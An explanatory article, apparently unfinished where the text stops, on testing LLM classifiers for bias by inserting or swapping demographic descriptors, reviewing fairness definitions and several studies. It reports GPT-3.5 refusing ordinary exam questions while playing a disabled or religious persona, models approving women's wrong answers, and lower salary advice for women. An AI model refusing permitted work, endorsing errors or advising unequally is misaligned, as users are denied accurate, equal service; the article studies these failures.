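# Inserting demographic descriptions into text to test whether LLM classifiers treat groups equally

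## The test and the ideas of fairness behind it

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can classify text as well as write it. For example, it can label a forum comment toxic or harmless, or a character in a story powerful or powerless. One way to check whether such a classifier treats demographic groups equally is to change only the group that a text mentions and see whether the label changes. The word or phrase that names the group, such as "Jewish" or "a Hispanic person", is the descriptor, and the two versions of the text form a counterfactual pair.

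"Some people are straight" and "Some people are gay" are both plain statements of fact, and they differ only in the word that names the group. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) examined a toxicity classifier that gave the sentence about straight people a 2% chance of being toxic and the sentence about gay people a 98% chance.

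The classifier had most likely learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. But a label can change for other reasons. Sometimes the two versions deserve different labels. For example, "That's so gay" is a familiar insult online, unlike "That's so straight." And sometimes the classifier is unstable and would have changed its answer after any small edit.

### How a language model labels a text

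The classifier in that example was an older kind of system, which learns a single task from many thousands of labelled comments. An LLM can classify text without those labelled examples. The user writes a prompt that contains an instruction, the text and a list of permitted labels, and the model picks a label. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of 22 English datasets for this kind of labelling, sets the task up as a multiple-choice question. Each label gets a letter, the instruction is to answer with exactly one letter, and the prompt ends where that letter should come.

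What happens next is arithmetic. For every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) the model computes a number, the logit, which is higher the likelier that token is to come next. Aarab keeps only the logits of the option letters and turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(yₖ | x) = exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Here x is the text, yₖ is one of the labels, vₖ is the logit of its letter, and the sum runs over all the available letters. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. A descriptor can change the probabilities considerably without changing the prediction. For example, with two labels and logits of 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. If adding a descriptor lowers the larger logit to 1.2, the probability of that label drops to about 0.55, which is still the higher of the two.

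Researchers can also let the model write freely and then extract the label from its text. *Beyond the Next Token* (2025) compares this approach with the one based on the next token. Another option is to have the model reason in writing before it answers. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) treats the reasoning and the label as one joint output, so a descriptor may affect the label through the reasoning.

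Accuracy is the share of texts whose predicted label matches the correct one, which is usually the one human raters chose. Aarab calls it the most common headline number in the classification literature. It can make a classifier look much better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. In Aarab's results, BERT, an older language model, had an accuracy of 0.91 at spotting sexist content with no training for the task. But the share it got right within each label, averaged over the two labels, was only 0.49, which is roughly what a system would score by giving every text the more common label.

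Two further rates distinguish the kinds of error. The true positive rate is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags as toxic. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and a classifier flags 80 of those along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Its true positive rate is 80%, its false positive rate is 10%, and its accuracy is 89%. If the classifier produces a score instead of a label, someone has to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

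### Group fairness

Definitions of group fairness take some statistic of this sort and require it to be equal across groups. Two of them come up constantly. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the correct answer and A for the group, with 1 meaning "toxic" for the first two and the values 0 and 1 standing for two groups in the case of A. Demographic parity is then the condition

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

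or, in words, the classifier flags the same share of texts in each group. For a toxicity classifier this would mean flagging equal shares of the comments about Muslims and the comments about Christians, even if people on the forum abuse one of the two far more often. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the acceptance rates matched. And when the true outcome is commoner in one group, even a perfect predictor breaks the rule.

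Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only cases with the same correct answer:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The condition requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. A classifier fails if it wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about Christians and 25% of harmless comments about Muslims. The condition's main appeal is that a classifier that makes no errors always passes.

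Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria depend only on how predictions, correct answers and groups are jointly distributed in the data, not on how the classifier arrived at a prediction. Two systems that most people would judge quite differently can therefore produce identical statistics.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from the single case. A decision is fair to a person, on their definition, if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. With X for everything else observed about the person, and Ŷₐ for the prediction that would result if the person's group were a, the condition is

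P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. Both sides concern the same person, who in fact has characteristics x and belongs to group a. Only the right-hand side imagines the group to be different.

Computing the imagined side requires a causal model, a set of equations for how a person's observed characteristics arise from each other and from unobserved background factors. One first estimates the background factors from what one knows about the person, then sets the group to a′ and recomputes everything that depends on the group, including the prediction.

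Their example is a car insurer that sets prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of a certain race like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer therefore overcharges them, even though it doesn't use race to set prices. This is unfair under the definition because changing a driver's race while holding aggressiveness fixed would change the colour of the car, and therefore the price.

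Tests on text borrow the definition but do something narrower. Garg and colleagues exchange one identity word for another and leave every other word in place, so nothing further along changes in the way the colour of the car does. They then require

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where f(x) is the score of the original text, f(x′) the score of the edited one, and ε the largest difference one is willing to tolerate. They concede that this is more limited than counterfactual fairness in general. It does sidestep an old objection, namely that race is too bound up with the rest of a life for anyone to change it and keep the person otherwise the same. Changing a word in a sentence is a perfectly clear operation. The cost is that a classifier may ignore the word "Black" and still react to other signals that go with it.

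Neither version of the definition requires the classifier to be accurate. A classifier that labels every text harmless satisfies both but is useless, which is a good reason to report accuracy next to any count of changed labels. Equalized odds and counterfactual fairness are also different criteria, and a classifier may satisfy one while completely failing the other.

The edit is made to one text at a time, but the published result is often a figure for a whole group. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had an LLM judge how powerful the characters in short stories were, before and after adding a demographic description. They report the change in accuracy for each group, such as a drop of about 6% when the character became a woman. This group statistic compares two versions of the same stories, whereas equalized odds would ordinarily compare stories about women with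 different stories about men. Averaging also hides some changes in individual labels, because a story that goes from a right label to a wrong one cancels out a story that goes the other way.

### Where the test comes from

Social scientists were varying identity while holding other traits constant long before language models existed. In audit studies of the labour market, researchers sent out pairs of trained applicants, one White and one Black or Hispanic, matched on traits such as height, age, dress and dialect, and counted who got the job. Critics objected that no two people are truly alike, that the applicants knew the study's purpose and might let it affect their behaviour, and that the cost kept the number of pairs small.

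Using invented applicants on paper avoids most of these problems. In the field experiment reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, assigning the names at random. Résumés with distinctively White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with distinctively African-American names. Each employer got up to four different résumés, rather than identical ones in pairs. The comparison worked because, over the whole sample, the same résumé was sent sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other.

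In the results per advertisement, about 88% of employers treated the two groups alike, mostly by calling nobody back. Some 8.4% favoured the White applicants and 3.5% the African-American ones. The 50% gap between the groups therefore came from a minority of cases, including some that favoured the African-American applicants.

The design is simpler with a language model. An employer would be suspicious of the same résumé sent under two names, but a researcher can submit both versions of a text to a model in separate sessions, and the model has no record of the other version. Any test that relies on names shares a weakness of the résumé study, because a name only suggests race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that some employers may not have noticed the names or inferred race from them.

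Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) took the step to text classifiers in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the fault to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. The classifier had overgeneralised from this difference.

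To measure the problem, they wrote sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"), and filled the blanks from a list of identity terms. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same templates, so they could compare false positive rates between terms. Adding 4,620 harmless passages to the training data, chosen to balance the worst-affected terms, cut the total deviation in false positive rates by about 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not cut it at all, which is fairly good evidence that the imbalance caused the problem, rather than a shortage of data.

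Dixon and colleagues also distinguish a biased classifier from an unfair use of it. If a classifier scores comments about being gay too high and a website deletes every comment with a high score, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If the website instead uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, the same people may see their comments published sooner than everyone else's.

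### Insertion and swap

An edit either inserts a descriptor into a text that had none or swaps one descriptor for another.

Jaipersaud and colleagues used insertion. Their stories referred to characters by labels such as "Protagonist1" and by the pronoun "they", with no mention of race, religion, politics or disability, and an LLM then wrote the demographic details in. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used a swap: 617 care records of older people in London, each in a male and a female version, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became an 87-year-old Mr Smith with reduced mobility. (Rickman compared summaries that LLMs wrote from the records, not labels, but the editing is the same.)

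Inserting a descriptor and swapping one for another allow different comparisons. An insertion can be compared with the unedited text, which *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) lists as one possible baseline for counterfactual measures. But it also makes the text longer and introduces a new subject. If accuracy falls after "woman" is inserted, part of the fall may come from mentioning any identity at all. Inserting "man" would show whether it causes a similar fall. A swap removes most of this difficulty because both versions mention a group. However, it has no neutral version, so a gap between Mr Smith and Mrs Smith does not show which of the two the model treats unusually. Inserting several descriptors in turn into the same text allows both comparisons but requires more runs.

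### The steps of a test

Tests of this kind differ a great deal in their details, but they all go through the same sequence.

1. Choose the attribute, such as religion, the groups within it, and the descriptors that will stand for those groups.
2. Edit the texts by insertion or swap and leave everything else alone. In a test of how LLMs rank emergency patients by urgency, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changes the patient's gender and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, history and medications. It leaves pregnancy and other sex-linked conditions out of the pairs, because a swap there would make no clinical sense.
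3. Classify every version with the same prompt and settings. Identical inputs can still give different outputs from one run to the next, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so it helps to measure that variation separately.
4. Compare the labels, probabilities or accuracy across versions, and also against a control such as the one in *Compared to What?* (2026), which sets demographic edits beside paraphrases that change a similar number of words.
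5. Interpret the difference, which means settling whether the correct label really stayed the same after the edit, and whom a wrong label would hurt in the use that somebody intends for the classifier.

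## A complete test: nineteen identities inserted into short stories

Jaipersaud and colleagues took almost all of these steps in one experiment on short stories. They mainly wanted to build a tool for writers and literary scholars that works out how a story portrays each of its characters. They added the demographic test to see whether the tool worked equally well when, say, the protagonist was disabled. The test covers nineteen groups with one procedure, and it shows how much the result depends on preparation steps that seem routine.

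### Stories with known labels

The task is to label each character's intellect, appearance and power as low, neutral or high. Intellect means logical and mathematical ability. Appearance covers physical features and clothing. Power is the influence, control or authority that a character has or acquires. "Neutral" means that the text gives too little information to decide, not that the character is average. If a character changes during the story, the ending counts most, so a ruler who loses everything should get "low" for power.

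The researchers wanted stories that convey these traits through what characters do. In their example, Sarah mutters algorithms while typing and breaks through a supposedly impenetrable firewall within minutes. The correct answer is high intellect, neutral appearance and neutral power.

They had GPT and Claude models write 2,000 such stories. For each story, they chose the genre, title, length and number of characters (up to five) in advance, and gave every character a role and a set of labels. For example, a model might be told to write a thriller called "The Last Witness" whose protagonist has high intellect, neutral appearance and low power. The model drafted several plans, picked the best, wrote several stories from it and picked the best of those. It had to avoid words that reveal the labels, such as "clever", "ugly" or "powerful". Most of the stories have between 5 and 30 sentences.

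The instructions also excluded demographic information, so the stories could serve as the unedited versions in the later test. Real fiction rarely has a version without demographic information to compare with.

Scripts then checked the length and the number of characters and searched for forbidden words. People read 100 randomly chosen stories to check whether the roles and labels fitted and whether the stories contained unintended demographic information. They found that the stories mostly followed the instructions, apart from some borderline phrases, such as "charismatic wedding planner" for a powerful character. Jaipersaud and colleagues describe this outcome in words, but a rate of agreement between the readers and the intended labels would have been more useful.

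### Direct labels and word lists

The simplest way to classify a story is to give Google's Gemini model the whole text and ask for the labels. Jaipersaud and colleagues tried four versions of this direct prompt. One asks only for the labels. The other three have the model reason step by step, make a plan and follow it, or split the task into smaller problems first.

They also tried an indirect method, in which one LLM reads the story and writes five words or phrases describing each character, and a different LLM assigns the labels based on that list, without seeing the story. In a variant, the first model gets one sentence at a time instead of the whole story. The idea comes from COMET, an older system that served as the baseline and can handle only simple sentences. Given "Alice gave Bob a cup of coffee", COMET might produce "generous, kind, thoughtful".

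All of this ran at temperature 0. The researchers chose Gemini because GPT and Claude had written the stories, and LLMs tend to favour text from their own family.

Direct prompting was the most accurate method, followed by word lists from whole stories, word lists from single sentences, and COMET. None was very accurate. The chart comparing them runs from 33%, which is random guessing among three labels, to 60%. The methods were generally better at recognising high portrayals than low ones, and for appearance they did much better on "neutral" than on either alternative. Direct prompting was less accurate on longer stories.

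### Inserting the identities

An LLM then added a demographic descriptor to the anonymous stories. The nineteen descriptors come from earlier research that assigned these identities to the models themselves.

| Attribute | Descriptors |
|---|---|
| Gender | woman, man, non-binary person, transgender woman, transgender man |
| Race | Asian, African, Caucasian or Hispanic person |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, atheist or (simply) religious person |
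| Political affiliation | supporter of Donald Trump or of Barack Obama, lifelong Republican or Democrat |
| Disability | able-bodied or physically disabled person |

The list is a bit uneven. "A religious person" overlaps with two other entries, the list has no Muslim person, and "African" isn't the usual word for Black Americans, presumably the group a US reader has in mind.

Gemini used the direct method to classify about 300 edited stories for each demographic category. The measure was accuracy change, which is accuracy on the edited stories minus accuracy before the edit.

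### What happened to accuracy

Accuracy on power fell after nearly every insertion. It dropped by about 6% when the character became a woman, but not when the character became a man. It rose slightly for "a religious person" and "a Caucasian person" and fell considerably for the other religious and racial descriptors. Jaipersaud and colleagues don't single out any disability or political group in their discussion. They publish the full results as bar charts without numbers on the bars, so the 6% drop for women is the only figure they give for a particular identity.

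The comparison between "man" and "woman" is the most informative, because both insertions add a gender but only one lowered accuracy.

The results for religion are harder to interpret. Gemini's accuracy fell for "a Christian person" and rose for the vaguer "a religious person". The drop for "a Christian person" doesn't fit the idea that Gemini does better with groups that are in the majority in the United States. The wording could explain these results, or they could be noise.

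Jaipersaud and colleagues report similar disparities for intellect and appearance, and say that adding demographic information reduced accuracy on all three dimensions. The most common new error was labeling a "low" portrayal as "neutral", which happened 344 times, or in 3.14% of cases. These figures imply about 11,000 labels in total.

Lower accuracy for a group doesn't necessarily mean worse treatment, because a wrong label can be less unflattering than the correct one. For example, Gemini might correctly label a character as powerless, but answer that there isn't enough information once the story says the character is Jewish. Gemini's training may have made it less likely to say negative things about a person whose group is stated, or the LLM that inserted the descriptor may have softened the portrayal a little. The total of 344 covers all the groups together, so it doesn't show whether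 accuracy dropped for women because Gemini read powerless women as neutral or because it underrated powerful women, a difference that would matter a great deal to a literary scholar.

For the same reason, the researchers' phrase "positive discrimination" is misleading as a description of the slight rises in accuracy. Higher accuracy for Caucasian characters means Gemini matched the intended label more often, including when that label was "low".

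### The trade-off between accuracy and evenness

Jaipersaud and colleagues measured each method's unevenness as the variance in accuracy between the groups within an attribute, averaged over the five attributes. Direct prompting was the most accurate method and the least even. The word lists were more even but less accurate, and those made from single sentences were the most even. Jaipersaud and colleagues keep this result in the shorter version of the paper but leave out the findings for individual identities.

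They describe the pattern as the trade-off between fairness and accuracy that is well known in research on algorithmic fairness. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, because the chart has only seven points, one per method, and the fitted line excludes outliers. COMET doesn't fit the pattern, since it was both less accurate and less even than the two LLM word-list methods. The paper is also unclear about whether COMET is fairer than direct prompting. According to the abstract, all the LLM methods beat COMET, the older baseline, on both fairness and accuracy, but the discussion of the chart counts COMET among the methods that are fairer than direct prompting.

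If word lists really do give more even results, it still doesn't follow that they treat groups more fairly in any interesting sense.

One reason is that inaccurate methods have less accuracy to lose. A system that guessed at random would get about a third of the labels right for every group, so it would look almost perfectly fair on this measure. The word-list methods are closer to random guessing in accuracy than direct prompting is, so some of their evenness may come from being worse at the task.

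The other reason is that a word list may hide the descriptor. Suppose Protagonist1, a Hispanic person, talks the guards into opening a gate, and the list reads "persuasive, bold, calm, resourceful, confident". Nothing in that list tells the second model, which assigns the labels, that the character is Hispanic. The descriptor could still affect the list itself, for example if the first model writes "manipulative" where it would otherwise have written "persuasive". This is less likely when the first model is given one sentence at a time, because many of the sentences don't contain the descriptor. That fits with the single-sentence lists being the most even. The advantage might shrink in an ordinary novel, where "she" or "he" appears in almost every sentence.

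A direct test would be to try to guess the descriptor from the word list. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) does something like this for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide on charges after reading a case narrative with the racial information removed. It fits statistical models that predict race from the redacted narrative, and compares them with a model that uses the full narrative and one that uses only facts the prosecutor must know anyway. If guesses from the stories' word lists were no better than chance, that would mean the descriptor couldn't be recovered from the lists. If the guesses were better than chance and the labels were still even across groups, that would be better evidence that the labelling model itself treats groups alike. Jaipersaud and colleagues report no check of this kind.

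Hiding the descriptor can be reasonable, and universities mark exams anonymously for similar reasons. It has to be done properly, though, and using a separate model for the labels probably matters here. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model first saw a scenario that stated a person's race and gender, then received a version without them and was told to consider only that version. Its answers still differed from those it gave when it had never seen the information. A single model that wrote a word list and then labelled the character in the same conversation might fail in the same way.

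The two kinds of method also used different models, which complicates the comparison. Direct prompting used Gemini alone. According to the main text, Gemini also wrote the word lists and GPT-4 turned them into labels, but an appendix reverses these two roles. If the main text is right, some of the difference in evenness may come from GPT-4 being less sensitive to demographic information than Gemini, rather than from the word lists. If the appendix is right, Gemini assigned the final labels in both cases and the comparison is somewhat cleaner. Running both methods with the same model throughout would show how much of the difference comes from the word lists.

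### Problems with the design

The correct labels come from the instructions for writing the stories, not from readers. This takes little effort and gives every character a label, but a model told to write a character with neutral power may fail to do so. In the Sarah example, I think many readers would choose "high" over "neutral", because power includes control that a character acquires during the story, and Sarah has just taken control of somebody else's computer system.

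 The hand check of 100 stories gives some reassurance about this, but without a rate of agreement it's hard to say how much.

Wrong labels can distort the results even though both versions of a story keep the same label. Suppose Sarah's power is labeled neutral, and Gemini first answers neutral, then high once the story describes Sarah as a woman. The change counts as a loss of accuracy, though many readers would prefer the new answer.

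The insertion step is the least documented part of the experiment. Jaipersaud and colleagues don't name the LLM that made the edits or publish the prompt, and the hand check covered the original stories. An LLM asked to make a character disabled may add a single phrase or rewrite the scene in which that character climbs a mountain. Some combinations must also have been very strange, because the genres include fantasy and historical fiction, with titles such as "The Elven Kingdom" and "The Roman Empire", and the descriptors include "a Donald Trump supporter". If Gemini labels a story about a Trump-supporting elf less accurately, the cause may be the oddity of the story more than Gemini's treatment of Republicans.

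For appearance, the descriptor may change the correct answer. "Neutral" means that the text gives too little information, and a phrase like "a physically-disabled person" gives some information about a character's body.

The experiment also has no control in which an LLM rewrote the stories without adding an identity. Such a control would show how much rewriting alone lowers accuracy. The researchers found that direct prompting did worse on longer stories, and inserting an identity usually makes a story longer. A few extra words probably don't matter much, and they couldn't explain the gap between men and women, but they might account for part of the general decline.

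Jaipersaud and colleagues write that demographic information "significantly" reduced performance, but they report no significance test or confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether chance explains the drop. The sample size is also ambiguous. "About 300 per demographic category" could mean 300 stories for each descriptor or for each attribute. The same caption mentions variation within categories, which suggests that a category is an attribute such as gender. In that case, the five gender descriptors had about 60 stories each, and with one label per story, a drop of 6 percentage points would be about four labels.

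Even with 300 stories per descriptor, whether chance could explain the 6-point drop depends on how many labels changed in each direction. The drop is a net loss of 18 correct labels. If 18 labels went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would be a very poor explanation. If 54 went from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right, the net loss would be the same, but 90 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The published results don't include these two counts. Nineteen descriptors and three dimensions also make 57 comparisons, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if the descriptors had no effect.

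The difference between men and women may still be real. It's large compared with the other effects the researchers describe, and earlier work gave reason to expect such a difference. But the experiment alone can't establish the size of the difference, and the smaller effects are best treated as suggestions for a further test.

### Later work

The models are from 2024. The paper cites Google's report on Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's on Claude 3, both several generations behind the models in use at the end of 2026. No one seems to have repeated the identity test with newer models.

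The accuracy result has had more influence than the fairness result. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) presents a software package that uses LLMs to collect what fictional characters do and infer their traits. Rosenbusch cites the study as evidence that LLMs are better than specialised neural networks at this sort of work, and as one reason for making GPT-4o the package's default model. The package has a good procedure for checking annotations by hand, and in a trial on *The Simpsons Movie*, Rosenbusch rated 95 of 100 annotations as completely correct. But the paper doesn't repeat the test with inserted identities, and an overall score like this wouldn't reveal a difference between groups.

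The most similar later experiment tested a different judgement. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 LLMs to rate, from 1 to 7, how likeable the people in six short employee profiles were. Each profile had a male and a female version, so that Dominic Reyes became Dominique Reyes and "he" became "she". The average rating was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the gender-swapped ones. In a separate test, changing only the pronouns of someone called Alex Wilson also had no significant effect.

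This is some evidence that newer models don't react strongly to a person's gender, at least in this task. It doesn't contradict the drop for women in the stories, because Mahmud and colleagues swapped genders instead of inserting them and compared ratings instead of accuracy. Half of their original profiles were of men and half of women, so a constant preference for one gender would largely cancel out in the two averages, although it could still show up in individual pairs. They also wrote the profiles to differ sharply in warmth, aggression and other traits that affect likeability. The models rated the attractive profiles about 6.2 and the unattractive ones about 2.2. With differences this clear, gender may have had little room to affect the ratings, whereas the characters in the stories were much harder to judge.

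## Who the description is attached to: the person in the text, the user or the model

The nineteen identities in the short-story experiment belonged to characters. The researchers who first used that list gave the identities to the model itself, with instructions such as "You are a Jewish person". A third option is to give the identity to the user who asks for the label. Here is one classification prompt in all three versions:

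| Who has the identity | Prompt |
|---|---|
| A person in the text | Sam, a Hispanic person, talked the guards into opening the gate. Is Sam's power low, neutral or high? |
| The user | I am a Hispanic person. Sam talked the guards into opening the gate. Is Sam's power low, neutral or high? |
| The model (an assigned persona) | You are a Hispanic person. Sam talked the guards into opening the gate. Is Sam's power low, neutral or high? |

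Sam does the same thing in all versions, so the correct label stays the same. But a changed label would indicate a different problem in each version.

If the label changes when the text describes Sam as Hispanic, the model judges people in a text partly by their group, which harms the people described, such as patients in care records. If it changes when the user is Hispanic, two people who submit the same text get unequal service. If it changes when the model plays a Hispanic person, the change reflects what the model associates with Hispanic people, such as assumptions about their competence or what they find offensive. This can happen even if no Hispanic person appears in the text or uses the system, and it matters most to people who rely on role-play, such as researchers who simulate survey respondents with LLMs.

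A result for one version doesn't reliably predict results for the others, mainly because only the third prompt, "You are a Hispanic person," instructs the model to behave differently, and the model has to infer how. A model might act out crude stereotypes when given that role and still label stories about Hispanic characters evenly, or play every role blandly and still misjudge the characters.

### Where the nineteen identities come from

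In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) asked whether assigning a persona to a model affects its reasoning on questions where identity is irrelevant. They used 24 datasets with fixed correct answers. Of these, 22 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and the other two covered sports and programming. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70b-chat.

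Three instructions were used to assign the persona, beginning "You are", "Adopt the identity of" and "Take the role of". Each also told the model to stay true to the role. Each accuracy figure averages nine runs, three per instruction. The main baseline was the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona.

In the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, accuracy for the physically disabled and religious personas was on average more than 35% below this baseline. This drop is relative, so a fall from 60% to 39% would count as 35%. The man, woman and Caucasian personas had no significant drop.

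Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the disabled persona and 49% for the religious one, but less than 11% for the personas defined by politics, race or gender. In one case, GPT-3.5 declined a law question on the grounds that, as a physically disabled person, it could not "physically perform tasks such as conducting legal research". When the researchers asked it directly, the same model replied that disability has nothing to do with ability in maths.

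Refusals explain only part of the difference in accuracy, though. When Gupta and colleagues compared personas only on questions the model had answered under both, the model was still 39% less accurate on college maths as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

The first instruction required responses that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", so GPT-3.5 had to estimate how much law a disabled person knows, and its estimate was very low. Telling it not to make stereotypical assumptions barely helped, but changing the persona to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions reduced the gap considerably. This fits the idea that the model was estimating the persona's competence.

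So the experiment is good evidence that GPT-3.5 had absorbed a stereotype, but much weaker evidence about how the model would treat a disabled user or label a story about a disabled character. "Woman" was the most accurate of the nineteen personas and "a religious person" was one of the least accurate. In the short stories, however, accuracy on power fell when a character became a woman and rose slightly for "a religious person". Predicting the second result from the first would therefore have been wrong for both groups. The placement of the identity may not be the only reason for this difference, because the models and tasks also differed.

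Gupta and colleagues count a persona as biased if accuracy drops significantly on at least one of the 24 datasets. By that measure, 80% of the personas were biased in the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 42% in GPT-4-Turbo. The criterion is lenient, because if each dataset independently had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, a persona with no real effect would have a 46% chance of being counted as biased. The figure for GPT-4-Turbo could therefore be mostly noise, unless the researchers' comparison of confidence intervals produced false drops less often than 2.5% of the time. The results for the disabled and religious personas in GPT-3.5 are less likely to be noise, because accuracy dropped significantly on more than 80% of the datasets.

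### Later tests of assigned personas

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B, with 100 MMLU questions in each of 18 subjects. The system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message, assigned a persona such as "You are a female" or "You are a migrant". Of the 720 comparisons between personas, 5 showed significant differences, and 2 of those remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

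With only 100 questions per subject, the test could easily have missed a difference of two or three points in any one subject. But the differences had no consistent direction across subjects and models, so a large general effect is unlikely.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, and they don't establish that the problem had gone away by 2025. Sorokovikova and colleagues tested sex, ethnicity and migrant status, but not disability or religion, where Gupta and colleagues had found the largest gaps. Their instruction also didn't mention the persona's abilities, and it required a single letter as the answer, so the model couldn't add comments about what a disabled person can't do. Newer models may well be better, but this comparison can't separate any improvement from the effects of changing the groups and wording.

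Another difficulty is that models differ in how far they will act out a role. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, instructed models to play a middle school student who is bad at maths. A one-sentence instruction had no visible effect, so they wrote a detailed one that listed the student's difficulties and asked for realistic mistakes. They then gave the models 100 school maths problems three times.

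When the models role-played a weak student, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 74%, while GPT-4-turbo's fell by only 4.6 points. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, stayed at 99%, but it wrote noticeably more hesitantly and often made an error and then corrected it. Adding a race to the description weakened the role-play in most of the models. Claude's accuracy in that role rose from 74% to 88–90%, whether the student was African American, White or Hispanic.

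If o1 scores 99% even when told to fail, the same score when told to answer as "a physically disabled person" is little evidence of whether it stereotypes disabled people. The stereotype might be absent, or the model might keep correcting its answers whatever role it is given. A test of assigned personas should therefore include a role that ought to lower accuracy, to check whether the instruction affects the answers. For a model like o1, it would be worth reading the reasoning as well as counting correct answers.

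The ranking of personas is also unstable. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested 41 personas on five small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It used 48 settings similar to those in earlier research, combining four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. The best and worst personas for a task changed from one setting to another. The question format affected the answers more than the temperature did. Larger models were generally more stable. But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 47% of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one setting were answered correctly in every setting.

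### Identities given to the user

Sorokovikova and colleagues also attached the identity to the user. In their second experiment, a male or female user gave an answer to an MMLU question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the difference between the sexes was significant, the model accepted the woman's answer more often. This also happened with wrong answers, which is a disadvantage for students because they learn less when their mistakes are approved instead of corrected.

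In the third experiment, the user asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver, in one of five fields. The researchers asked each model each question 30 times per identity. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 (27.8%) showed a significant difference, and in many cases the models suggested lower salaries for women than for men. The researchers also combined the attributes that drew the highest suggestions into one identity, "male Asian expatriate", and those that drew the lowest into another, "female Hispanic refugee". The models suggested significantly higher salaries for the first identity in 35 of 40 comparisons.

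They conclude that salary advice reveals bias better than knowledge tests do. That's plausible, but they changed both the task and who was given the identity. The prompt gave it to the model for the exam, and to the user when the model marked an answer or gave advice. Salary advice is also a more sensitive measure than a multiple-choice answer, because an effect too small to change the answer can still shift a salary by a few thousand dollars. Running the salary question with "You are a woman", or the exam with "I am a woman", would have helped to separate the effect of the task from the effect of who has the identity.

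*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) provides some evidence on the second combination. It describes an earlier experiment that put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. So knowledge tests can reveal unequal service when the identity described is the user's. However, these biographies conveyed education and fluency, which may affect a model more strongly than sex or ethnicity.

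*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama3 and Qwen3 gave different answers depending on the user's ethnicity and gender in all five applications it covered, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits.

Whether a test finds a difference between groups can even depend on how the prompt states the user's identity. In an example from *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B answered "yes" to a health question when it had no information about the user. When the prompt began with "The user is" followed by a gender, the model answered "yes" only for a non-binary user. When it began with "I am" followed by a gender, the model answered "no" for all three genders.

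Across the whole experiment, with seven models and more than 10 million responses, average answers were similar however identity was conveyed, but the gaps between groups varied. Explicit statements of identity generally produced larger gaps than subtler cues such as past conversations. Where the identity appears in the prompt may also matter. *Position is Power* (2025) compared user identities in the system prompt with the same identities in the user's message and, according to Weeber and colleagues, found larger biases with the system prompt.

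### Asking how a group would label the text

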